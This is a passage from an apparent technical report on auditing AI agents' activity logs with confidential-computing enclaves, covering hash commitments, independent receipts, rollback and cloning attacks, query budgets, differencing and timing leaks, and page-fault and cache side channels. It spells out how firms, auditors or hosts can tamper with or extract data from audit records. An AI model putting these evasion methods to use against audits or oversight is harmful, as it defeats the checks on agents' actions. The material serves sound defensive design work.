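An inclusion proof shows that one record belongs to the tree. The firm supplies the record and the 20 neighbouring hashes on the path to the root (640 bytes), and the auditor recomputes the root. After the audit, the firm can explain one of the three payments by revealing its record and proving that it comes from the committed log. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt every record with its own key, so a firm can hand over the keys to three records and no others. But they derive the keys for each batch of records from a single key, so a court that obtained that key could read the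 whole batch.

A consistency proof shows that a later tree contains all of an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order, with new records only at the end. The firm supplies the hashes of about 20 subtrees. The auditor combines some of them to get the old root, and all of them to get the new one.

The counting enclave needs neither proof, since it reads the whole log and can recompute the root, but consistency proofs would let the auditor check the log sooner. Under the design described so far, the auditor collects nightly hashes all summer but learns whether they are consistent with one another only in October, when the enclave repeats the calculation. With nightly Merkle roots and consistency proofs, the auditor could check each morning that the firm had only added to the log.

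### Log commitments and sequence numbers

Both structures protect against deception by the firm once someone else holds a copy of the latest hash, as the auditor does in the purchasing audit. The log with 980,000 records doesn't match the September 30 commitment, so the enclave stops. It also stops if given the genuine but older log from September 28, because the auditor, not the firm, decides which commitment is current.

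The firm can still rewrite anything it hasn't yet committed to. With nightly commitments, it has up to a day to change about 11,000 records, which is long enough to add an approval after noticing that one is missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues shorten this period by committing to small batches. They compute a Merkle root *Mₜ* for each batch and link it to the previous one:

Rₜ = Hash(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

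Deleting an entire batch breaks the link between the batches on either side of it. The prototype publishes each *Rₜ* on a public blockchain. With batches of 100 records, this costs $2.30 per 100,000 records, and the system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per record. At those rates, covering the purchasing log for the quarter would cost $23 and add 512 megabytes of storage and less than a minute of processing. In tests, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork, with no false alarms.

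Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several places to record commitments and find that a timestamping service or a public append-only log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if the parties have agreed on it beforehand. They reserve the blockchain for disputes between parties with no such agreement. In the purchasing audit, the auditor can simply keep the 92 nightly hashes. But an opponent in a later lawsuit would have received none of them and might not trust the auditor's copies, so a firm that expects such disputes has a reason to publish its commitments.

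Publishing the nightly hashes also helps against forking, where a firm sends one series of hashes to its regulator and another to its insurer. Each series would look consistent on its own. Comparing the hashes for a single night would expose the fraud, but the two recipients may not know about each other. A public record makes the comparison automatic, provided that everyone knows which entries belong to the firm. Otherwise, the firm could publish two series under two identities.

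Sequence numbers also help, though less. If the agent's software numbers every record, a gap shows where one is missing, whereas a wrong hash shows only that something has changed. A firm can delete a record and renumber the rest, unless it has already committed to the original numbers. Numbers that come from another organisation, such as a bank's payment references, are harder to fake.

The table shows which failures each defence catches. For commitments, it assumes that the firm committed to the records before it tampered with them.

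| Defence | Omission | Alteration | Truncation | Rollback | Forking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or Merkle tree held only by the firm | No | Only if the later hashes stay as they were | No | No | No |
| Sequence numbers held only by the firm | No | Deletions, unless the firm renumbers | No | No | No |
| Commitments sent to one auditor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Commitments that all auditors can compare | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

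A commitment does not preserve the log. A firm that regrets what it committed to can claim it lost the log, so the audit plan should treat a missing log as a failed audit.

### Events that never reached the log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the "No" entries under omission are unavoidable. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every payment above $10,000. The claim is true in one possible history, but in another the agent also made an unapproved payment above $10,000 that nothing recorded. Both histories produce the same log, with the same signatures, hash chains and commitments. Any rule that reads only these records has to give the same verdict in both cases. If the rule supports the claim in the first history, it also supports the claim in the second, where the claim is false.

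Even an incomplete log can disprove the claim that every payment had approval, if it shows one payment that has no approval in a complete set of approval records. A count of 3 unapproved payments can therefore disprove the claim, but a count of 0 would not prove it, because payments missing from the log can make the count too low. Missing approvals can make it too high.

Current logging tools allow many omissions. In a test by Dai and colleagues, cited by Zhao, a hash chain over the log that an agent's software kept of its own activity flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested a recorder on ten scenarios. It captured every expected call to a model or tool, but only about 65% of the types of evidence that the scenarios should have produced. *Auditable Agents* (2026) finds that retries, approvals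 and handovers between agents rarely appear as identifiable steps in current records, which makes it hard for an audit to count missing approvals.

Legal duties to keep logs won't solve the problem by themselves. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, from December 2027 at the earliest, but as Zhao notes, the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

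### Records kept by someone else

Omissions can be detected by comparing the log with a second record that the firm does not write. In a teaching example with made-up records, Zhao describes an agent that emails documents for a company. Its signed, hash-chained log passes every check and contains three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Comparing the two records does not establish which of these happened.

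A bank could do the gateway's job in the purchasing audit. It would encrypt a list of the quarter's payments above $10,000 for the enclave, and the counting program would compare this list with the log. A payment that appears only on the bank's list may have been omitted from the log, and one that appears only in the log may have been fabricated. The auditor would see only the number of mismatches. The agent would need its own account or payment credentials, because otherwise payments by staff would look like omissions.

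The bank doesn't know who approved a payment inside the firm, so approvals need an independent record as well. Zhao recommends a separate authorisation server, run by another team, that records each approval before the action and ties it to details such as a payment's payee and amount. An approval for $1,000 then couldn't cover a payment of $15,000. A confirmation stored by the agent's own chat window would not count as an independent record. An auditor who suspects the firm as a whole would still have to ask whether the team running the server is independent enough.

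Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that every service an agent contacts should issue a receipt:

1. The agent presents an access token containing its owner's public key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request, then writes a receipt with the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the response.
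3. The service encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it with its own key, and publishes it in a public log.

A receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create and is smaller than half a kilobyte. The design protects an agent's owner against whoever operates the agent, but an auditor could use it to guard against the owner. The firm would give its decryption key to the enclave, which would match the receipts with the log. Anyone who knows the agent's token can count its receipts without the key, because the unencrypted part of each receipt identifies the signing service and includes a hash of the token.

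Figuera acknowledges that an agent leaves no trace if it avoids services that issue receipts, and that a service can collude with the firm. A supplier that benefited from an improper payment might collude, though a bank probably wouldn't. The public log's operator could also withhold some receipts, since an inclusion proof shows that a returned receipt is genuine but not that the operator returned them all. Downloading the whole log would prevent this, though it would take some resources. The greatest obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. For now, an ordinary bank statement is a more realistic second record.

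### Recording the agent from inside an enclave

Another approach is to run the agent where it can't avoid the log. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* describes Omega, a system that denies agents direct access to the network. Every tool call has to pass through the runtime that keeps the log, and the runtime first checks the call against a policy. The policy can require the user's permission for particular calls, such as bank transfers, so the same runtime could record both the transfer and the approval.

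This attested capture also addresses a general problem with signed logs. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. If the enclave generates the key and never releases it, the firm can't use it to sign records of its own.

Omega's design uses privilege levels in AMD's processors to separate agents from the runtime, but the prototype does not yet use them, so a compromised agent might be able to interfere with the logger. The researchers estimate that adding the separation would slow agents by at most 0.03%. Omega's threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels.

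Attested capture also covers only the agents that run inside the system. The firm could start a second copy of its purchasing agent on an ordinary server, give it the same bank credentials, and leave those payments out of the log. To prevent this, the bank would have to accept the agent's payments only with a key that exists inside the attested runtime. Otherwise, the auditor would still need the bank's list of payments.

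### Why an enclave forgets

The purchasing enclave runs once and keeps no state, so a commitment from the auditor is enough to identify the current log. An enclave that answers questions over several months must also keep a record of its own past activity. For example, it can enforce a query budget only if it has a correct count of the answers it has already released.

An enclave saves data on the host's disk, sealed with a key that only the same program on the same chip can derive. The host can't read or change the sealed file, but it can keep a copy and put it back later. The enclave will accept the old file because the enclave itself wrote it.

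*ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains that a running enclave can detect an old version of its files by keeping a hash of them in memory, as long as the memory itself is sound. After a crash the hash is gone, and the restarted program can't distinguish an attack from a power cut. The paper's example is a program that allows ten password attempts and stores the count on disk. An attacker who repeatedly crashes the program and restores an earlier version of the disk gets unlimited attempts.

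A query budget fails in the same way. Suppose the auditor hosts the enclave and is allowed 10 answers. The auditor copies the disk at the start, asks 10 questions, cuts the power, restores the copy and restarts the machine. The enclave finds a valid file showing that it has released nothing, and answers 10 more. The auditor can repeat this until it has learned far more about the log than the firm agreed to disclose, and all the certificates will be valid.

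A firm that hosts the enclave could get around a limit on the number of runs by rolling the disk back to an earlier state, which would erase the enclave's record of the runs made since then.

*Chimera* (2026) points out that even enclaves that protect a whole virtual machine can't guarantee that they resume from their latest state. In a system where several machines vote on each decision, a machine that has voted can be restored to its state before the vote and made to vote again.

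### Monotonic counters

The standard defence is a monotonic counter, which can go up but never down. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, describe the usual procedure. The enclave hashes all its data into a digest *D*, combines this with the counter's value *c*, and signs the result:

seal = Sign(Hash(D ‖ c))

Each update increases the counter. When the enclave restarts, it checks the signature and the data, and accepts them only if *c* equals the counter's current value. An out-of-date file contains a lower number, so the enclave rejects it.

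A suitable counter is hard to find. Early versions of SGX had one, but TDX and SEV-SNP do not. According to Hartono and colleagues, an SGX counter takes 80 to 250 milliseconds per write and wears out after about 1.05 million writes. Continuous use would wear it out in one to three days. A trusted platform module, a security chip found in many computers, takes about 25 milliseconds per write and lasts for 300,000 to 1.4 million writes. These limits hardly matter for a query budget that changes a few times a quarter. But if the purchasing agent's software incremented an SGX counter for each of its 1,000,000 records, the counter would be almost worn out by October.

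Systems that write often therefore increase the counter once per batch of changes. The host can then roll back any changes made since the last increase. *CVM-STORE* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator choose how much can be rolled back. A crash can lose one or two batches, depending on whether new changes wait until the previous batch is safe.

To enforce a query budget, the enclave should count an answer against the budget, wait for the counter to confirm the change, and only then release the answer. If it released the answer first, the auditor could read it and cut the power before the count changed. Chu and colleagues describe a related mistake that no rollback protection can correct. If a program answers without first forcing its new count onto the disk, an attacker can crash it before the count is saved, without having to restore older data.

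An accidental crash can also make an honest host appear to have rolled back the log. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) describes a machine that fails after increasing the counter but before saving the matching data. On restart, the saved number is lower than the counter, as it would be after an attack. A counter inside one machine also ties the enclave to that machine, which is inconvenient in a cloud because providers regularly move programs between servers.

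### Keeping the latest state on other machines

Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by keeping the counter or the data in several places. ROTE stores counters in SGX enclaves on a group of machines. Nimble maintains a protected ledger of changes. Rollbaccine, by Chu and colleagues, copies disk writes to backup machines and works below the file system, so applications need no changes. In LCM, by Brandenburger and colleagues, each client keeps a short record of what it has seen and sends it with its requests, which lets the enclave and the clients detect inconsistencies.

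| System | Reported cost | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 1–3 milliseconds per write with four servers | Several machines with SGX |
| Nimble | 208 times slower than Rollbaccine on write-heavy work | The application must indicate what to protect |
| Rollbaccine | At most 19% in most tests; 71% lower throughput in one with very frequent forced writes | Backup machines |
| LCM | 2–28% lower throughput than the same SGX database without it | Clients that trust one another |
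| CVM-Store | About 1% for writing and 1–19% for reading large files | A trusted outside counter service |

Some of these systems only detect a rollback, so an attack stops the service. Rollbaccine can also recover the lost data and continue. Detection may be enough to enforce a query budget, because a stopped audit discloses nothing more.

LCM has low overhead, and it guarantees that once a dishonest host has shown two clients different histories, the host can never merge those histories without one of the clients noticing. But it assumes that all clients are honest and trust one another, which makes it less suitable for a log audit, where the firm and the auditor are adversaries and either may also be the host.

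The other systems require trust in additional machines or services. Keeping every backup with the same cloud provider would weaken the protection, because a provider attacking the enclave could interfere with all the backups at once.

### Authorised restores

A strict counter also blocks legitimate restores. After a faulty software update, an operator may need to go back to yesterday's version, and most rollback defences would treat this as an attack. Burke and colleagues built Rebound to allow such restores. An administrator requests the old version, and a trusted monitor checks the request against a policy. If the policy allows it, the monitor restores the data under a new, higher counter value and records who asked and why.

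The monitor also seals the history of all versions into the current state. If the list of backups were separate, an attacker could show the administrator an old list with its matching old seal and trick them into restoring a version the firm had since withdrawn. In tests with software releases, Rebound added less than a second to simple jobs and less than 5% to complex ones.

An audit would need a stricter policy on restores than a software team does. A restore could recover a damaged log or return to an earlier version of the program, but it should never lower the count of answers already used. Both the firm and the auditor should have to authorise any restore, because either could gain from returning to an earlier state.

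### Cloned enclaves

A host can also cheat by running two copies of an enclave at once, without restoring an old file. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, analysed 72 proposed SGX applications, mainly from their published designs. They found 14, or about 20%, vulnerable to cloning. Of these, 11 had no protection against either rollback or cloning, and the other 3 had counters that stopped rollback but not cloning. Databases did worst, with 9 of 14 vulnerable.

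Cloning works because the processor identifies an enclave by its program and doesn't distinguish between copies. SGX prevents a host from copying a running enclave's memory, but the host can still start the same program twice. Both copies have the same measurement and derive the same sealing key, so either can decrypt data the other has saved. A client that checks the attestation can't tell which copy it has reached.

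The BI-SGX system shows how a clone gets around a counter. It resembles an enclave audit, in that data owners upload encrypted data and researchers send it functions to run on the data. Originally, the host could answer a request for one dataset with another. A proposed repair gave each dataset a unique number from a monotonic counter. Briongos and colleagues defeat the repair as follows:

1. The host starts two copies of the enclave and gives each a different dataset.
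2. The first copy increases the counter. The host pauses it until the second copy has done so too.
3. Both copies read the counter and get the same value, so they seal two different datasets under one number.

When a researcher later requests the dataset with that number, the host can supply either one. In a log audit, one could be the full purchasing log and the other the same log without its last 20,000 records. A log commitment from the auditor would still expose the substitution, because it depends on the log's content and not on a number the enclave assigned.

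The attack on a query budget is simpler. If the auditor starts five copies of the enclave from the same sealed file, and each copy has 10 answers left, the auditor can collect 50. A counter won't prevent this if the enclave reads it only at start-up, since every copy starts with a valid file and then keeps its own count in memory.

The study covered only SGX, but a host can also start the same confidential virtual machine more than once. The purchasing audit is partly protected because each enclave generates a new key pair and the firm encrypts its log for only one of them, so a second copy couldn't read it. A design that seals a long-lived key to the program, as *Auditor-in-a-Box* does, is more exposed unless something outside the enclave keeps track of the copies.

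Briongos and colleagues earlier built CloneBuster, which detects other copies of an enclave on the same machine by the way they compete for the processor's cache. It works on existing cloud machines and adds about 800 lines of code to the enclave. Sommer and colleagues rely on an outside service instead. Their enclave gets a new sealing key each time it starts and must pass attestation again before it receives the storage keys, and the counter service rejects copies.

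A log audit with only two parties could use a simpler method. If the auditor hosts the enclave, the firm can number the answers. Before releasing each answer, the enclave sends the firm a new nonce and requests the next number. The firm signs each number only once, so neither an old file nor a second copy would produce an extra answer. If the firm hosts the enclave, the auditor can do the numbering. Whichever party numbers the answers could block the audit by refusing to sign, so the plan's rules on refusals should cover this too.

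## What the released answers reveal

Even if the hardware works perfectly and the firm supplies the whole log, the auditor learns something about the log from every answer. The firm needs to know the most that a permitted answer could disclose, even if the auditor wrote the query to steal data.

### An upper limit on leakage

The limit depends on how many different answers the auditor could receive. If each answer is one of *m* possible values and the auditor gets *k* answers, there are at most *mᵏ* possible sequences, so

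leakage ≤ log₂(mᵏ) = k × log₂(m) bits

*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015), a thesis on measuring leaks in software, proves this limit for a single output. A program reaches the limit when the secret alone determines the output and all outputs are equally likely.

| What the auditor receives | *m* | *k* | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 | 1 bit |
| One count from 0 to 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 1 | About 20 bits |
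| Agentic Witnessing: 40 questions, four possible answers | 4 | 40 | 80 bits |

Each bit can at most double the auditor's average chance of guessing a secret in one attempt. Twenty bits could therefore turn a one-in-a-billion chance into about one in a thousand. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains why this measure, called min-entropy leakage, suits an attacker who sees only a few outputs, whereas the more familiar mutual information describes an average over many uses. It also cites the "miracle" theorem, which shows that the same limit holds whatever the attacker's goal, such as guessing part of a secret or guessing it within three tries.

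The purchasing count can reveal at most 20 bits of a log that runs to hundreds of megabytes. But 20 bits are enough to encode any price up to $10,000, to the cent. The firm could ask for a narrower format that reports every count above 100 as "more than 100". That leaves 102 possible answers, or less than 7 bits, and the auditor loses little. Four bands (0, 1 to 5, 6 to 50, and more than 50) would reveal only 2 bits, but the auditor could no longer distinguish 3 unapproved payments from 5.

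### Whether 80 bits protect a key

Rowstron argues that a cap of 80 bits per session makes it infeasible to reconstruct a 256-bit key. This is correct for a single session, because 176 bits would remain unknown and nobody can try 2¹⁷⁶ keys. However, the agent in the enclave keeps no memory between sessions, so each new session allows another 40 questions.

Rowstron describes an attacker who asks for the key one bit at a time ("Is the first bit of the secret key 1?"). An attacker might get two bits per question by telling the agent which of the four permitted answers to give for each possible pair of bits. Four sessions would then be enough to extract 320 bits, more than the whole 256-bit key. Three might be enough if the attacker has a way to test candidate keys, because only 16 bits would remain unknown and a laptop can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

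Shorter secrets are at risk even in one session. A random password of 12 printable characters contains about 79 bits.

The firm signs a ticket for every session, so it could refuse to sign a fourth. But it would have to count sessions across all its auditors, because a regulator and an insurer could each extract half of a key and combine the halves. A stricter cap would also obstruct honest audits, since seven of Rowstron's 21 repository audits needed more than 40 questions.

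### When a few bits are enough

How much an answer reveals depends on what the recipient already suspects. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a password check. Checking one guess against a random 64-bit password leaks on average about 3.5 billionths of a billionth of a bit, but the check leaks a full bit if the attacker's guess already had an even chance of being right.

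Business secrets are often closer to the second case. Suppose a competitor has heard a rumour that the firm is buying batteries from a certain supplier, which would mean it is planning an electric product, and gives the rumour even odds. If the competitor can get one yes-or-no question into an audit, it will learn whether the rumour is true. A cap on the number of bits released therefore protects random keys much better than it protects facts that outsiders already suspect.

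Harmless-looking answers can also disclose a secret when combined. Suppose the auditor asks how many unapproved payments above $10,000 are among the first 600,000 records of the purchasing log, and then among the first 599,999. If the answers are 1 and 0, record 600,000 is such a payment. This is called differencing. An auditor who doesn't know where to look can find such a record with about 20 counts, by repeatedly halving the range. If the plan also allows totals, the difference between two of them gives the exact amount.

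An obvious defence is to refuse any answer about a small group of records. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed how to get around this. Suppose the enclave refuses to total fewer than 100 payments, or all but fewer than 100, and the auditor wants to know the amount of the firm's only payment to one supplier. The auditor asks for four totals, with invented figures:

- payments in the first half of the quarter: $33,000,000;
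- payments in the second half: $27,000,000;
- payments that were in the first half or went to the supplier: $33,018,200;
- payments that were in the second half or went to the supplier: $27,000,000.

Together, the first two totals include every payment once. The last two do the same, except that they include the payment to the supplier twice. The sum of the last two is $18,200 higher, so the payment to the supplier was $18,200. Each total covers about a thousand payments, so the enclave releases all four.

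Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases allow this attack and that a suitable way to divide the records is usually easy to find. Very strict size limits make a database useless for statistics and still don't secure it. They are even less suitable for audits, which often look for rare events. A minimum of 100 would block the question about unapproved payments, since only 3 payments match it. Random noise can obscure the difference between two totals, but it would also obscure a count of 3.

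### Signals outside the answer

The limit of *k* × log₂(*m*) holds only if *m* counts every outcome the auditor can distinguish, not just the values in the answer field. A malicious query can return the correct answer and still send stolen data through something else the auditor can observe.

*Differential Privacy Under Fire* (Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, 2011) demonstrated several such routes in PINQ and found some in Airavat. Both systems run outsiders' queries on private databases and add noise to the answers. One query always returns zero but takes an hour if a certain person's record shows something embarrassing, and less than a second otherwise. Another uses up part of the query budget when it finds the record, and the attacker then checks how much is left. In Airavat, a query can be written to attempt a forbidden operation only when it finds the record, so the attacker can infer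 that the record is there if the system refuses to release the result.

In the purchasing audit, a counting program could wait between 0 and 1,023 seconds before finishing. If the auditor can measure that delay to the second, the delay carries 10 bits in addition to the 20 in the count. A yes-or-no query that can also crash, and can finish at any of eight recognisable times, has 24 possible outcomes, so it can reveal 4.6 bits instead of 1.

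Honest queries can leak information through timing too. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) warns that if a test takes much longer on some records than on others, the total running time can reveal that the slower records exist. It recommends making running time depend as little as possible on the data.

Rowstron's system closes some of these routes. Its filter accepts answers only in lower case, so capital letters cannot carry a message. But the 80-bit figure leaves out timing, and in a test of the system on its own code, simple questions took between 16 and 126 seconds to answer. Rowstron expects variable network delays to hide much of this variation. They may hide small differences, but not a deliberate hour-long pause. He also suggests a constant response time, such as 20 minutes, but did not build it. At that rate, 40 questions would take more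 than 13 hours, whereas his longest complete audit took 85 minutes.

### Fixing the format and the release time

A small trusted program around the query can close most of these routes. It releases a message of fixed length at a fixed time, and if the query crashes or runs too long, the message contains only "error". The firm counts "error" as one more possible answer when it calculates *m*.

*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) describes a sandbox for untrusted code in SGX enclaves that pads or cuts every output to a length fixed in advance. The purchasing audit's encrypted private record also needs a fixed length, because the auditor can see how long it is and a malicious query could vary the length to send a message.

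Hunt and colleagues describe two options for fixing the running time, but implemented neither. Code that may finish at one of eight set times can leak three bits. A single finishing time leaks nothing, but every run then takes as long as the slowest, which wastes a lot of time if running times vary widely. They also warn that code with access to random numbers can choose a different bit of the data to leak on each run, and eventually leak all of it.

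Haeberlen and colleagues built a stricter defence, because in their setting even one leaked bit breaks the guarantee. Their system, Fuzz, gives the query a fixed time to process each record and substitutes a default value if processing runs over. In tests of five attacks, the difference in running time between databases with and without the target record fell below a microsecond. Three ordinary queries became 2.5 to 6.8 times slower, and the slowest took 12.7 seconds for 10,000 rows. At the same rate, 1,000,000 purchasing records would take about 21 minutes, which hardly matters in a quarterly audit.

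The auditor also loses the error messages. If the real log contains a date format that was missing from the dummy records, the auditor will receive "error" and have to guess why. The parties could agree on a few fixed error codes, but each code adds a possible answer.

### Refusals and query review

When a system checks each answer before releasing it, its refusals can reveal sensitive data, according to *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin. Suppose an auditor knows that three payments total $45,000 and asks for the largest. The enclave refuses because the answer, $15,000, would show that all three payments were the same. It would have released a larger figure, which would not have shown which payment was which. An auditor who knows this rule can therefore infer from the refusal that each payment was $15,000.

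The solution is for the enclave to decide whether to refuse a question without using the data, based only on the questions asked and the answers already released. The auditor could then have predicted any refusal, and so learns nothing from it. Because the enclave can't check the data first, it must refuse any question that might expose a record, even when the true answer would be harmless. In the example, it would refuse to give the largest payment whatever the three amounts were.

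People can review queries before they run, and Rowstron suggests letting the firm approve each question. The auditor's questions would then no longer be secret from the firm, which could reject the ones it fears most. Restricting the query language makes review easier. Boenisch, Munz and colleagues (2021), in *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization*, observe that systems that accept queries as code give attackers a full programming language to exploit. A language that offers only filters, counts and totals has no command for waiting or crashing. But it limits what the auditor can ask, and it doesn't prevent differencing, which needs only filters and counts. A reviewer therefore has to compare each new query with all the earlier ones, including those from other auditors.

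### A shared query budget

A query budget caps the number of answers, or the total bits of information in them, that auditors may receive. Haeberlen and colleagues attach the budget to the database rather than to the person asking, because people can collude. Once the budget is used up, the system must never answer another question about that data.

For the purchasing log, the firm and its auditors could keep a shared ledger that deducts bits from the quarter's budget for every answer. Five counts of 20 bits each would use up a 100-bit budget. The deduction has to depend on the permitted format, not the actual answer, or the remaining balance would itself leak data.

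The ledger also has to persist between sessions. Schnabl and colleagues require statelessness partly to prevent covert channels, so the ledger should store only charges and query hashes. *Elephants Do Not Forget* (2024) warns that a rollback could reset the budget, so the ledger also needs rollback protection.

When auditors share a budget, one may find that another has already used it up. A dishonest firm could hire a friendly auditor to use up the budget on trivial questions before the regulator arrives. Reserving part of the budget for the regulator would prevent this. The firm would still have to add up all the shares when judging its risk, since their holders might cooperate.

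A new budget each quarter also gives less protection than it seems to, because the same secret may appear in every quarter's log. An auditor allowed 80 bits a quarter could collect 320 bits about a supplier's bank details or an access token in a year. The firm can replace its tokens regularly to limit this, but it can't expect suppliers to change their bank accounts every quarter.

No formula gives the right size for the budget. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026), which describes a "leakage ledger" for AI assistants that work with private documents, advises basing the budget on the risk of inference that the user accepts. Its tests included a planted secret code with a million possible values, which takes about 20 bits to identify. At a budget of about 23 bits, the mathematical guarantee no longer protected the code, although the code never appeared in the test answers. A firm could start from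 the smallest secret it needs to protect, but if that secret is a single yes or no, the only safe budget is zero, so the firm would have to reject queries that touch on it.

### Following up a bare number

These restrictions leave the auditor with very little to investigate. An answer of 3 doesn't show whether the payments were for $10,500 or $900,000, whether they all went to one supplier, or whether the approval system was down that day. The auditor can ask the firm, but then depends on the firm's explanation.

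Staged disclosure lets the auditor learn more about the flagged records without opening the rest of the log. The parties agree on the stages before the audit. For the purchasing log, they might be:

1. The enclave releases the count.
2. If the count is above 0, the enclave releases the month and a broad price band for each flagged payment, and whether any two went to the same supplier.
3. If the firm cannot explain a payment within 30 days, a neutral reviewer reads its full record, with bank details and access tokens removed.

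The encrypted records in Agentic Witnessing and in the purchasing design could supply the details for the third stage, but only if the firm unlocks them. The enclave could instead encrypt a copy of the flagged records for the reviewer during the audit, and the contract would specify when the reviewer may open it. The firm would have to trust the reviewer not to open it early. Splitting the key between the reviewer and a second independent party would reduce that risk.

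Staged disclosure releases far more information than the count. Just identifying which 3 of 1,000,000 records matched takes about 57 bits, and the text of a single record can contain thousands. A malicious query could also flag the records its author wants to read, such as a competitor's contracts. The firm should therefore agree to later stages only if it has read the selection rule or has convincing evidence of what the rule does.

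The number of records needs a cap too. Without one, the reviewer would receive all 2,079 payments above $10,000 if a faulty query flagged them. With a cap of 20, the enclave could use the auditor's nonce to choose a random sample, so the firm couldn't steer the choice towards harmless cases.

When the flags are often wrong, reviewing them exposes more of the firm's confidential conversations unnecessarily. A reviewer who read all 118 flagged conversations in the supplier audit would mostly see confidential negotiations in which the agent had done nothing wrong. The reviewer could instead start with a random 20, of which about 3 would be misleading on average, and ask for more only if the misleading ones were serious.

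## What the host can observe while a query runs

A query budget limits what the auditor learns from the answers, but the host can also learn about the log from how a query runs, even though it can't read the enclave's memory. It can see which parts of memory and disk the query uses, in what order and for how long, and these often depend on the data.

What the host observes threatens the log's secrecy when the host is a cloud provider or the auditor. An auditor who hosts the enclave has the best opportunity to extract data from the log, because the auditor also writes the query and can design it to leak. A firm that hosts its own audit could learn only about the query, if the query is hidden from it. For example, if the program did extra work only for payments above $10,000, the firm could infer the threshold.

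### What remains visible

The host still manages the machine. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), the host's hypervisor can choose which physical memory an enclave gets, interrupt or pause the enclave at any time, and control its disks and network devices. Each of these powers lets the host observe something about the enclave's behaviour.

| What the host can see | How it sees it | Finest detail |
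|---|---|---|
| Memory pages in use | It blocks a page, and the enclave stops when it needs that page | 4,096 bytes |
| Data in the processor's cache | It times its own memory accesses | 64 bytes |
| Disk reads and writes | The enclave has to ask the host for them | One disk sector |
| Execution steps | It interrupts the enclave with a timer | One instruction |
| Changes in encrypted memory | On some AMD chips, it can read the ciphertext | 16 bytes |
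| Network traffic | It carries the packets | Size and time of each packet |

Suppose each record in the purchasing log takes up 512 bytes, and the enclave loads the log into a database that indexes payments by amount and approval. Eight records fit on a page, the unit in which a computer manages memory, so the log fills 125,000 pages. The database uses the index to go straight to the three unapproved payments, so the host sees it access three pages of the log.

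The host can now infer that the answer is probably 3. It can also estimate when the payments took place, because it observed the enclave filling its pages in order as the log arrived, and each page covers about one minute of the quarter on average. Someone who knew when the firm had paid a certain supplier could tell that this payment probably lacked an approval.

A full scan hides the three payments if it treats every record alike. The program reads all 125,000 pages in order and does the same arithmetic for each record:

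count ← count + p × s × a × u

Here *p* is 1 if the record is a payment call, *s* is 1 if the call succeeded, *a* is 1 if the amount is above $10,000, and *u* is 1 if the payment has no recorded approval. Each is 0 otherwise. An ordinary "if" statement would run extra instructions only for the three matching records, and the host might notice those instructions.

A malicious query can leak far more than a careless one because it can encode data in its choice of which of the 125,000 pages to touch. Each access can send the host almost 17 bits, so 16 accesses are enough to pass on a 256-bit key. The limit on what the answers reveal gives no protection against an auditor who hosts the enclave or works with the host. In that case, either the firm has to read the query or the parties have to use a query language in which every operation is a full scan.

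### Text recovered from page faults

*Controlled-Channel Attacks* (Xu, Cui and Peinado, 2015) showed how much a host can learn just from which memory pages a program accesses. In the attack, a malicious operating system blocks access to selected pages. When the protected program tries to access one, the processor raises a page fault and hands control to the operating system, which records the page, unblocks it and lets the program continue. The attacker later compares the list of recorded pages with lists from an unprotected copy of the same program.

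They tried this on three widely used pieces of software:

- A font library drew the text of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, letter by letter. The order in which it used its code pages revealed the letters, and all ten attempts recovered the whole book without an error.
- A spell checker looked up each word of the book in its dictionary. The pages it touched identified most words and narrowed others down to a few candidates. After a statistical model of English had chosen among the candidates, 89% to 90% of the words were exactly right.
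- An image library decoded 18 pictures. Detailed areas take more work than plain ones and caused more page faults, so the attackers could draw recognisable outlines of most pictures.

Each attack needed only one run. The attacks slowed the font library by a factor of 3.7 on one system and 32 on another. A user might notice this, though a screenful of text still took only half a second on the faster system. Xu and colleagues used prototypes of two protection systems, Haven and InkTag, rather than SGX chips. But Haven was designed for SGX, which also lets the host control the page tables.

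The three programs had no bugs in the usual sense, but their developers never expected the operating system to be the attacker. Most databases and text-search tools that an auditor might load into an enclave were also written without that threat in mind.

A host can still track memory accesses when the enclave protects a whole virtual machine. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) notes that SEV-SNP does not stop the host from doing this through page tables. Intel's TDX puts the page tables out of the host's reach, but *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) found that the host can get the same information from Intel's memory-management functions. One function blocks a range of pages and another unblocks it, so the host can track accesses by keeping every page blocked except the one in use.

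### Cache lines and single steps

A page in the purchasing log holds eight records, so a page trace alone doesn't show which one the program read. The processor's cache can reveal this. It stores recently used data in 64-byte lines, and Hornetz and colleagues found that a host can time its own failed reads to tell whether an enclave's line is in the cache. They combined this technique with page blocking on three generations of Intel server processors, and the resulting traces would be precise enough to identify a single record.

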